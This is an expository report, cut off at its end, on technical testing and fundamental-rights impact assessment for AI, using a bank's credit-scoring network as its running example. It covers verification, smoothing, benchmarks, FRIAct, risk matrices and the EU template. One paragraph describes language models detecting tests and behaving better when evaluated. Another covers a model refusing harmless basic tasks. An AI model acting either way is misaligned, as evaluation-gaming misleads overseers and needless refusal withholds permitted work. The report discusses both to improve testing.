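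Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, including those that nobody has tested. They produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. The bank might use the network in one branch for three months and ask its loan officers and applicants what went wrong. ISO/IEC say that such results are not necessarily reproducible, because they include subjective assessments. This is a problem for standardising ethical impact, because a field trial is the only one of the three methods that directly shows what happens to people.

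### What formal verification can handle

A simple way to prove local robustness is to follow ranges of values through the network. Take a network with a single neuron, which scores applicants by this rule:

score = 3 × income − 2 × debts

A bank scores applicants by subtracting twice their debts from three times their income, both in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores above 10. An applicant who earns €50,000 and owes €20,000 scores 15 − 4 = 11. If each figure could be wrong by up to €500, income lies between 4.95 and 5.05 and debts between 1.95 and 2.05. The lowest possible score is then 3 × 4.95 − 2 × 2.05 = 10.75, which is still above 10, so this one calculation shows that no combination of errors in that range would change the decision.

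In a deep network, a verification tool repeats this calculation layer by layer. The ranges tend to become wider than necessary because simple ranges don't capture how the neurons' values depend on one another. If the final range includes scores on both sides of the cut-off, the tool can split the inputs into smaller regions and check each one separately, but the number of regions can grow very quickly and the tool may run out of time.

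Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that 13 tools competed on 30 sets, containing 3,618 problems in total. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

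The networks in the 2026 competition ranged in size from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, which the tools could not necessarily verify. Size is only part of the difficulty. One set of problems used two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify small images. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow, with about 70,000 parameters, and let each colour value change by only 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale. Even on undisturbed images, the two networks were right only about 60% and 62% of the time. The competition's only sentence classifier had about 4,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

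A bank's credit network might have a few dozen inputs and some tens of thousands of parameters, well within the range of sizes these tools work on. For such a network, the harder problem is deciding what to prove. Some of the most useful properties were also awkward to state until recently. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of the competition's specification language could not express a property that involves running the same network twice. Comparing an applicant with an otherwise identical one who earns more requires such a property. The version released in 2026 can express it.

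Formal proofs also depend on conventions. Computers round numbers, so a tool's calculation may differ slightly from the network's. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only within a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could then prove a property and another refute it, and the judges would have to accept both results. For 2026 the organisers required valid counterexamples to meet the conditions exactly and fixed the software version they used to check them, much as a test standard fixes the speed at which a laboratory pulls a steel bar.

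### Randomised smoothing

When a network is too large to verify, a provider can change the classifier so that a guarantee is easier to prove. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a method that builds a new classifier from an existing one. To assess an application, a bank would make many copies of it, add random noise to the figures in each, run the original network on all the copies and take the most common decision.

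The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the network gives the most common decision on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed decision then stays the same for any change to the application smaller than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below a point about 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

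Suppose σ = 0.5, and the network approves 90% of the noisy copies and refuses 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If income is measured in units of €10,000, a mistake of less than about €6,400 in the applicant's income alone could not turn the approval into a refusal.

The formula works because moving the application by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the share of approvals falls from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. With σ = 0.5, that share reaches one half when d = 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, and beyond this distance the majority could change. The proof does not depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size.

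The guarantee reduces accuracy. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds a typical error of €5,000 to every figure, which would blur real differences between applicants. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With modest noise, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images, and on 49% they could also guarantee the answer within a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3 they used more noise, and the guaranteed share fell to 12% and accuracy on unaltered images to 44%.

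The bank also has to estimate pA from a limited number of copies. If the network approves 90 out of 100, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true probability is above about 84%, which reduces R to about 0.49. Testing more copies would narrow the gap between the observed approval rate and this lower bound. The method also doesn't suit some inputs, such as "has a mortgage", because it is unclear what adding a little noise to them would mean.

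Most importantly for the applicant, the certificate covers only whether the decision stays the same, so a certified decision can still be wrong. If the network refuses a good applicant on 90% of the noisy copies, the same formula guarantees the wrongful refusal.

### Testing for rare failures

Where no proof is available, the tester has to sample. Suppose that a failure is something everyone can recognise, such as the network giving two different scores to the same application. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

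(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. This is practical for a credit network, because a computer can score 30,000 applications very quickly. It would be much harder if a person had to judge each result.

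The tests must also be representative, meaning they resemble the cases the network will process in use. If only 300 of the provider's 30,000 applications come from self-employed people and there are no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for the whole group but 3/300, or 1 in 100, for the self-employed.

Now suppose the provider sells the same network to another bank, where 40% of applicants are self-employed. The failure rate there could be as high as about 0.4%, or 1 in 250, which is 40 times the figure in the provider's documentation. That figure applied to the network's use with one population of applicants, and it stopped being valid when the population changed. ISO/IEC give a similar example of a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women, which may perform differently where 80% of speakers are men.

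The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to collect fresh data regularly while the network is in use, and to test whether the network still meets the original thresholds. High-risk uses need more frequent checks. A bank could test every week whether identical applications get identical scores. But it may take years to learn whether this month's borrowers repay, so a change in the rate of wrongful refusals could go unnoticed for a long time.

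### Language models and agents

A credit-scoring network produces one number for each applicant, but the bank's chatbot can produce any text. If an applicant asks why the bank refused them, there are thousands of acceptable answers and many more bad ones. The tester can't compare the reply with a stored answer, so a person or another model has to grade it.

The chatbot may also answer the same question differently on different days, or react to a trivial change in wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both effects on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times. The usual measure, single-try accuracy, is the share of all answers that are right. They also calculated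 a stricter measure, the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure of consistency. A small gap between models on a single try can become a large gap in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

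If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular versions of a question. Among the top 12 models, most question families with any failures had them on exactly one of the four versions. A tester who picked one of the other three would have found no failures.

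Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, so these figures are not failure rates for a bank's chatbot. People also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original questions right. The results are still a good reason for a standard to specify how many times a tester must repeat and reword each question, because a single-try score doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary.

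Models can be less sensitive to wording than people are. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models with human survey answers. When the researchers paraphrased questions about values, people answered consistently about 85% of the time, and eight of the models always did. Reversing the order of the options in another survey question lowered the share of people choosing one answer by about 4 points. The same change shifted a Mistral model's answers by about 11 points and an OpenAI model's by almost nothing. So a tester can't assume that a model which is stable under one harmless change to a question will be stable under another.

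A language model may also recognise when it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. A language model could do something similar without anyone having programmed it to, because it may learn from its training text what a test looks like. Some models have written in their reasoning that they are probably being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the 3/n bound describes only its behaviour in tests, however many the tester runs. Building tests from real conversations and checking samples of actual use would help, but both bring back the privacy problem.

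Agents are also hard to test because each action can affect the ones that follow. Suppose the bank asks an agent to process an application by fetching payslips, writing to the employer and updating the file. A mistake in the letter changes the reply, which changes what the agent does next. With ten possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion possible sequences. ISO/IEC advise using statistical methods on such sequences only when the range of possible outputs is small enough and the tester can run enough sequences. An agent that can write any letter probably doesn't meet those conditions.

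Finally, a single language model may serve a bank, a school and a clinic. ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods requires a domain with clearly defined attributes, where the domain is the set of inputs a network is supposed to handle. The provider of a general-purpose model can hardly list every use in advance. The bank can define a domain for its own chatbot and test within it, but it usually knows much less about the model than the provider. It may also have to repeat its tests when the provider updates the model.

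### Benchmarks and their answer keys

Providers often support their claims about language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and their results are easy to compare, so they seem a natural basis for a standard. However, a benchmark's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is meant to measure, depends heavily on the questions and the key.

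Mistakes in tests are common even where questions have a right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. A model that understood the physics perfectly would have lost marks on those questions. The 99 were not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole benchmark could be quite different.

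Easy questions have the same problem. Before Kelly and colleagues published their benchmark, they audited 251 families of questions that people had found simple. They threw out 115, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or versions that didn't match.

An ethics benchmark has these problems and a deeper one, because its answer key records somebody's opinion on contested questions. If a question asks whether a lender may use an applicant's shopping history, a high score means that the model agrees with whoever wrote the key. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype tests discussed earlier, let the people who wrote the questions decide what "stereotype" meant. An ethics benchmark also tests only how a model answers when asked. A model might give the approved answer about respecting applicants and then write a humiliating refusal letter.

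Scoring can also involve value judgements. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures because they felt that models should not refuse harmless basic tasks, and this lowered the model's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. That seems reasonable for a task like counting mugs. But some requests in a safety benchmark are dangerous, and refusing them may be correct. The designers have to decide which requests a model should refuse, and a standard that adopted the benchmark would also adopt those decisions.

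### Robust and unfair

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone from one district, whatever they earn. This is unfair, but the network is locally robust for an applicant who lives there, because no error in income or debts changes the decision. A verification tool could prove this robustness. The network would also give the same answer in 30,000 repeated tests, and its accuracy might barely fall when the tester added noise. According to NorwAI, ISO/IEC accepts in its survey of ethical concerns that they may arise even when a system is technically flawless.

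A tester could add a property, for instance that the decision must stay the same when only the district changes, and the tool could check that as well. But the network might infer the district from the shops in an applicant's bank statements, and then it would pass the new test and still refuse the same people. To detect this, the tester would have to compare approval rates among real applicants, or find out who would have repaid. Both depend on who applies as well as on the network. The harm also depends on other facts, such as whether a refused applicant can borrow elsewhere.

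Technical properties are still worth standardising, because fair treatment usually depends on them. If a €50 typing mistake can get an applicant refused a loan when they are far from the cut-off, they have a good complaint under almost any theory of fairness. Fairness measures also need a stable network, since a measured gap between groups means little if the same applications later get different decisions. People who disagree about demographic parity can probably agree on these technical requirements, which makes the requirements easier for a committee to write.

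A standard could also apply robustness tests to each group separately. It might require the provider to report the share of applicants in groups A and B whose decision would stay the same if their income were recorded with a €500 error. Two laboratories with the same network and data should get the same figures. If the decision stayed the same for 98% of group A and only 85% of group B, applicants in group B would be much more likely to lose a loan because of a clerk's mistake. The provider would have a good reason to investigate, even if the committee had not agreed on a definition of fairness.

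## Rating how likely and how severe a harm to rights would be

A test can show that a clerk's typing error would lead a bank to refuse an applicant a loan, but it can't measure how badly the refusal would affect the applicant's rights. The bank still has to judge this for its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Assessors usually rate effects they can't measure by judging how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Some methods turn these judgements into numbers and calculate with them, while others keep them as words.

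### FRIAct: a score for each right

In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues propose FRIAct, a method that gives an AI system a score out of 100 for each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that the system might affect.

The assessor starts with a questionnaire about the system as a whole. Open questions cover its purpose and the people it affects. Multiple-choice questions cover topics such as data, transparency and human oversight, and each answer carries either a risk level from 1 to 10 or a narrower range from which the assessor picks a level. For example, the range is 5 to 10 if the bank relies on the system's decisions but a person can override them. A few answers, such as that nobody could correct unfair behaviour, stop the assessment. The assessor averages the levels within each section, then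 averages the sections to get the questionnaire risk indicator (QRI).

Next, the assessor takes the rights one at a time. Severity has two parts, each rated from 1 to 10. Intensity is how bad the harm would be at worst, and effort of remediation is how hard it would be to put right:

severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) / 2

Before the bank starts using the system, the probability is simply a likelihood rating from 1 to 10. Afterwards, it is the average of that rating and a "robustness" score, which falls as accuracy rises. A system that is right 80% of the time gets 10 − 8 = 2. Multiplying severity by probability gives the impact significance (IS) for that right:

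IS = severity × probability

Finally, the assessor converts the QRI to a scale of 100 and combines the two:

FRIAct score = 0.3 × QRI + 0.7 × IS

A right that scores below 50 passes. From 50 up to 75, the developer has to reduce or monitor the risk before continuing. At 75 or above, the system can't go ahead as planned. Cosentini and colleagues give IS more weight because it concerns the particular right, but they call the exact weights "of course arbitrary" and say the same of the pass marks.

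The ratings also have verbal descriptions. An intensity of 5 or 6 is "serious", and 9 or 10 is "catastrophic". A likelihood of 1 or 2 is "rare", while 5 or 6 is "moderate", meaning that the harm could happen regularly if certain factors align. These descriptions help, but they don't include percentages, so assessors have to decide how often "regularly" means.

### LoanLens, an invented credit-scoring system

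Cosentini and colleagues demonstrate FRIAct on a fictional bank, in a case they designed with help from an employee of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. A conventional machine-learning model gives each applicant a credit score based on factors such as repayment history, spending and wealth. A language model from an outside provider then combines the score with the applicant's documents. A loan officer questions the language model through a chatbot called LoanLens and makes the final decision. The officer can override the score but has to give reasons.

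The team rated nine rights, imagining each time that the bank had wrongly refused a loan. They gave human dignity the maximum intensity of 10, because a wrongful refusal can undermine a person's sense of agency and worth. The right to marry and found a family got 6, since people may need a loan to start a family. Every right got 2 for effort of remediation and 1 for likelihood, and the team justified both figures by the strong human oversight. With a QRI of 31 before deployment, the calculation for dignity is:

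severity = (10 + 2) / 2 = 6

IS = 6 × 1 = 6

FRIAct score = 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5

The results for all nine rights are:

| Right | Intensity | Severity | Score before deployment | Score after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity; freedom to conduct a business; property; integration of people with disabilities; access to services | 10 | 6 | 13.5 | 18.6 |
| Family and professional life | 8 | 5 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
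| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 17.0 |
| Liberty and security; right to marry and found a family | 6 | 4 | 12.1 | 16.5 |

The published score for family and professional life after deployment is 17.0, but this comes from a small multiplication error.

Every right passes easily, and it is hard to find ratings that would make one fail. If the team had decided that wrongful refusals were almost certain and raised the likelihood for dignity from 1 to 9, the IS would be 54 and the score 47.1, still a pass. The two rights with a severity of 4 would pass even with a likelihood of 10. After deployment, no likelihood rating could make dignity fail, because the formula averages the likelihood with the robustness score of 2. Even a likelihood of 10 gives a probability of 6, an IS of 36 and a final score of 37.5.

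The low likelihood rating also needs more support. A rating of 1 means that the harm would occur only in exceptional conditions, yet the credit model is required to be right only 80% of the time. Loan officers would therefore have to catch nearly all of its wrongful refusals for the rating to hold. Human oversight lowers the score in three places, since it has its own section in the questionnaire and also determines the ratings for likelihood and effort. If busy officers accept whatever the chatbot suggests, all three reductions are unjustified.

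Averaging can also hide a bad answer. The questionnaire used after deployment has an extra section on ownership and control, which got 10, the worst possible rating. This raised the QRI from 31 to 41 but each right's final score by only three points. As a safeguard, FRIAct requires the assessor to highlight and describe any section that reaches 75 out of 100, which is probably more useful to a reader than the three-point increase.

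The nine rights don't include privacy, data protection or non-discrimination. This is odd for a system that processes people's documents and spending records, especially as Cosentini and colleagues name women, foreigners and people with disabilities as groups that algorithmic bias might affect. They describe the case as a toy example, so it isn't evidence about any real lender. But a real bank could make the same omission, and no formula would reveal it, because a formula can only use the ratings it is given.

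### Mantelero's ratings in words

The law professor Alessandro Mantelero also rates each right separately, but without numbers. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out a method in which the assessor gives every affected right a risk level of low, medium, high or very high. The level depends on four things:

- how probable the harm is
- how many people it could reach, which Mantelero calls exposure
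- how grave it would be
- how much effort it would take to overcome

The assessor works out likelihood from probability and exposure, and severity from gravity and effort. The assessor then combines the two ratings in a matrix, which has four levels along each side and assigns a risk level to each combination. The risk is low when both ratings are low, and very high when both are very high. The combinations in between involve more judgement, because whoever designs the matrix has to decide, for example, how a very severe but improbable harm compares with a mild one that happens all the time.

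Mantelero works this way for two main reasons. First, the ratings are expert judgements about rights, which have no unit of measurement, so a figure such as 13.5 would make the ratings look more precise than they are. Second, keeping the ratings separate means that good data protection can't make up for humiliating refusals, a trade-off that the AI Ethics Impact Group also ruled out.

FRIAct also treats each right separately, so the two methods differ less on this point than on numbers. But FRIAct adds the same questionnaire score to every right. In the LoanLens case, that score accounts for 9.3 of the 13.5 points for dignity, which is partly why the nine results are so close together.

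The method is already in use outside academic papers. In 2025, the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, published a model for such assessments, developed by a working group that Mantelero led, along with four real cases. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the authority released free software for these assessments on 7 October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, rates each one on the four indicators and then enters measures to reduce the risk. The program then recalculates the remaining risk. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

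Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, adapts the approach for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission's research directorate published this advice in May 2026, with a disclaimer that it isn't official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the advice includes examples of how AI can affect the rights in 35 articles of the EU Charter. One example is that credit scoring can affect consumer protection, which the LoanLens team also did not rate. A long list of examples seems more likely to keep teams from forgetting rights than a more refined formula.

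### What multiplication does to ratings

Suppose an assessor at the bank compares two risks before deployment. One is that someone leaks applicants' bank statements, which is unlikely but would be catastrophic and almost impossible to undo. The other is that the network wrongly refuses people, which is likely and would be serious and take substantial effort to put right.

Two assessors might agree with every word of this and still choose different numbers. FRIAct's descriptions each cover two numbers, so "catastrophic" can be 9 or 10 and "serious" can be 5 or 6. The bands for effort of remediation work the same way. If each assessor gives intensity and effort the same number, that number is also the severity score. The results could be:

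| | Leaked statements | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 9 × 4 = 36 | 6 × 7 = 42 |
| Second assessor | 10 × 4 = 40 | 5 × 7 = 35 |

The first assessor would tell the bank to deal with wrongful refusals first, and the second would tell it to start with the leak, even though they agree on the facts and on how bad each harm would be.

Ratings of likelihood and severity are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Multiplying the two ratings treats a severity of 10 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is. Multiplication also gives a rare catastrophic harm (10 × 1) the same score as an almost certain but negligible one (1 × 10), though few people would call the two equally serious.

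This problem doesn't arise with true quantities. If the bank expects a 4% chance of losing €900,000 and a 7% chance of losing €600,000, the expected losses are €36,000 and €42,000. Changing the unit from euros to cents multiplies both figures by 100, so their order stays the same. On an ordinal scale, any numbers that keep the ranking are equally valid, and switching to different numbers can change some gaps more than others. In the example, replacing 9 with 10 and 6 with 5 keeps the more severe harm on top but reverses the order of the products.

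Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a reliable ranking for only some pairs of risks. If one risk is at least as severe as another and at least as likely, its product will be at least as high whatever positive numbers the assessors use, as long as the numbers keep the order of the ratings. When one risk is more severe and the other more likely, the order of the ratings doesn't show which risk is greater. The assessor has to decide how much extra likelihood outweighs a given amount of extra severity, but multiplying the scores fixes that trade-off without anyone having discussed it.

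Adding the questionnaire score creates a further problem. Take a right with a severity of 10, so that the harm is catastrophic and nearly impossible to remedy, and a probability of 6, so that it could happen regularly under certain conditions. If the QRI is 20, the result is:

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (10 × 6) = 6 + 42 = 48

This is a pass. With the QRI of 31 from the LoanLens case, the score would be 51.3 and the developer would have to reduce the risk. The system could therefore pass if the provider improved its general answers about data and monitoring, even with the same ratings for the right in question. Changing the weights from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8 would raise the score with a QRI of 20 to 52, so the developer would again have to reduce the risk. Cosentini and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are arbitrary, but here the choice of weights determines whether a catastrophic harm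 needs any further action.

FRIAct could avoid this particular result with a rule that a catastrophic harm always requires mitigation unless it is rare. That would be closer to the minimum requirements the AI Ethics Impact Group chose for its labels. Someone would still have to choose the cut-off, but people could debate a rule written in words.

### Why a grid of words keeps part of the problem

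Replacing the numbers with words removes the multiplication, so a change from 9 to 10 can no longer reverse a ranking, but other difficulties remain. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined grids of this kind, which engineers and managers widely use for physical and financial risks. Cox assumed that each risk has a true size, equal to its probability multiplied by its consequence, and investigated how well a matrix ranks risks by that size.

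A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell. Suppose it has only four cells, with probability and severity each running from 0 to 1 and anything below 0.5 counting as low. A risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and a risk of 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24 are then both in the low-probability, low-severity cell, although one is 24 times the other. Real matrices have more cells, but Cox found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

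A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the four-cell grid rates a risk as low if both inputs are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Consider these two harms:

| | Probability | Severity | True size | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| Harm B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Harm A is four times as large as harm B but gets the lower rating. Such reversals can affect a whole list of harms. If probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every harm, each one that the grid rates medium is smaller than each one it rates low. Cox concluded that when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many harms to rights probably follow this pattern, since small annoyances are much more common than ruined lives.

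Mantelero has a good reply to some of these criticisms. Cox's argument assumes that each risk has a true size, which a matrix can misstate, but a violation of dignity has no such size. A matrix for rights is better understood as a record of how people have agreed to treat each combination of likelihood and severity than as a rough measurement. If they want a very grave but improbable harm to rank above a mild but common one, they can set the matrix that way, and it would be a mistake to multiply the ratings instead.

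The reply works less well for probability and exposure, which do have true values. If the assessor counts a 24% chance as low and a 26% chance as medium, a tiny difference can move a right from one cell to the next. The assessor also has to decide which population to use when measuring exposure. Suppose the network wrongly refuses most applicants who use sign language in video interviews. They are a very small share of all applicants, so exposure is low if the assessor counts everyone, but very high if the assessor counts only the people whose right not to suffer discrimination is at stake. The words would be the same in both assessments, so a market surveillance authority could easily miss the difference.

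### Whether different assessors agree

Assessors can disagree when they rate the same harm to rights. Cosentini and colleagues describe FRIAct as replicable, but they give only one set of ratings for LoanLens, so it isn't clear whether another team would also have given dignity a 10. The disclaimer on Mantelero's advice for researchers warns that reviewers could quite plausibly judge very similar projects differently, including how serious the ethical issues are.

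In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt studied how people used matrices to rate hazards in travel and public leisure. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and they still disagreed widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the disagreements partly to differing beliefs and worldviews. These probably matter at least as much when people rate harms to privacy or dignity as when they rate physical hazards, although the study didn't test that.

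Words for probability also cause trouble. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from climate reports that used terms such as "very likely", which the reports define in percentages. People's interpretations differed widely and often departed from the official definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them. The researchers recommended giving numbers alongside the words. An assessment method could do the same for likelihood, for example by defining "unlikely" as between 1 and 10 wrongful refusals per 1,000 applicants. This wouldn't help with rating severity, because there is nothing to count.

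A standards committee could test agreement by having two teams rate the same system. Some of their ratings would match by chance, and Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each team rates 60% of rights low, 20% medium, 10% high and 10% very high. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42% of rights. If they actually agree on 65%, kappa is (0.65 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raw figure of 65% looks much better mostly because both teams rate so many rights low. For ordered ratings, the committee would probably use weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between low and very high as worse than one between low and medium.

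Agreement between two teams' ratings would show only that the method gives consistent results. If both teams work for lenders, they may agree that being refused a loan is a minor inconvenience, while applicants may consider it a serious harm.

### Can a right be violated a little?

Some lawyers object to rating harms to rights. In their view, a right is either respected or violated, and the law exists to prevent violations, not just to limit them. If the network refuses a woman because of her ethnicity, the bank can't defend itself by showing that it rated the impact as low. The objection is strongest for absolute rights such as the ban on torture, which no other interest can outweigh. Ratings can also mislead, because a manager who reads that a right has "passed" with 13.5 out of 100 may think that the law permits that level of risk.

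Rating likelihood is fairly easy to defend against this objection. Even if every violation is equally a violation, the bank doesn't know in advance whether its network will cause one, and it makes sense to care whether the chance is 1% or 50%. Rating severity is harder to defend, but courts do it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, ill-treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to count as inhuman or degrading. The European Court of Human Rights considers factors such as how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects, and sometimes the victim's age, sex and health.

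The EU's Court of Justice does something similar with privacy. In a 2018 case, Spanish police wanted the names of people using SIM cards in a stolen phone. The court held that access to this information was not a serious interference with privacy, so fighting ordinary crime could justify it. A serious interference would have required a stronger justification. Courts in such cases use severity to help decide whether a violation has occurred, but they still answer yes or no. In an impact assessment, the bank should probably first check whether the law forbids what it plans to do, and only then rate the risks that remain.

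The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos, in *Assessing the (Severity of) Impacts on Fundamental Rights* (2025), try to set legal criteria for severity so that assessors don't have to rely on their own sense of how bad something is. Such criteria would help with ratings like those for LoanLens, whose team gave every wrongful refusal an intensity of 10 for dignity. That leaves no higher number for treatment that courts have found degrading. An assessor who had to justify a rating by the duration of the harm, its effects and the vulnerability of the people affected might well choose a lower figure for most applicants and keep 10 for the worst cases.

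However, legal criteria don't provide a unit of measurement. Courts weigh these factors case by case, without a formula, and have so far decided few cases about credit-scoring systems. Two careful lawyers could apply the same criteria and still disagree about whether a refusal is a medium or a high interference, though they could say which factor they disagreed about.

### Scoring in Canada and HUDERIA

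Canada's federal government has gone furthest in scoring impact numerically. Its departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. Officials answer multiple-choice questions about the project, the data, the kind of decision, and how lasting and reversible its effects would be. Each answer carries points, and the percentage of the maximum score determines which of four impact levels the system falls into, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels bring stricter duties; at levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision.

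Officials also score points for measures that reduce the risk. If they earn at least 80% of the points available, the tool takes 15% off the impact score. For example, a system with an impact score of 52% is at level III. It stays there with 79% of the mitigation points, but with 80% its score falls to about 44%, which is level II, and the department may let the system decide without a human.

Mantelero criticises this scoring. With a single total for the whole system, good answers about everything else can mask a serious effect on one right, which Mantelero's method is meant to avoid. The Canadian approach does have the practical advantage that every department uses the same questions and points to sort thousands of possible projects into four sets of duties. Officials who disagree about whether a system deserves level III can see exactly which answers put it there.

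The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has its own method, HUDERIA. It covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. Mantelero also criticised a 2021 version, and the Council's committee on AI adopted the current one in November 2024. Assessors consider how grave a harm would be, how many people it would affect, how reversible it would be and how likely it is. They also consult the people affected, who could point out problems that the bank's own staff would miss. HUDERIA isn't binding, and governments can adapt it to their own rules, so it offers shared terms more than comparable results.

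### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers, including banks in the EU, will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Commission also plans to offer it as an online tool.

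The Commission's announcement describes a series of questions that follow Article 27(1). It doesn't mention rating likelihood or severity, and Article 27(1) doesn't require it. The bank must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It must also describe the specific risks of harm to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The bank may therefore be able to meet the duty with a written description alone. But because the Act defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, a description that covered neither would be poor.

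Leaving out the scores would avoid the problems of multiplication and arbitrary weights, but it would leave the authority with long texts that are hard to compare. One bank might write that wrongful refusals are "possible but limited" and another that they are "a significant concern", even if both had nearly the same network and the same applicants. A compromise would be to require a separate rating in words for each right, with reasons, and a percentage for the likelihood wherever the bank has data.

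*Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* also lets a bank refer to, or copy in, the relevant parts of its existing data protection impact assessment, which EU data protection law often requires. This saves effort, but in advice for researchers reported by Rijo, Mantelero argues that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights and tend to describe everything in terms of personal data. A bank could fill much of the form with details of how securely it stores bank statements and write very little about what happens to the people it turns down.

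## Setting the pass mark

Once a bank has measured or rated a harm, someone has to decide how much is too much. Until then, the measure describes the network without requiring the bank to do anything. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) count setting the level of acceptable risk among the most critical value choices in regulating AI. They explain that regulators can't avoid this choice because, without fairly concrete criteria, assessments become arbitrary, companies can challenge them in court, and developers don't know what to aim for.

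### How safety regulators decide what is tolerable

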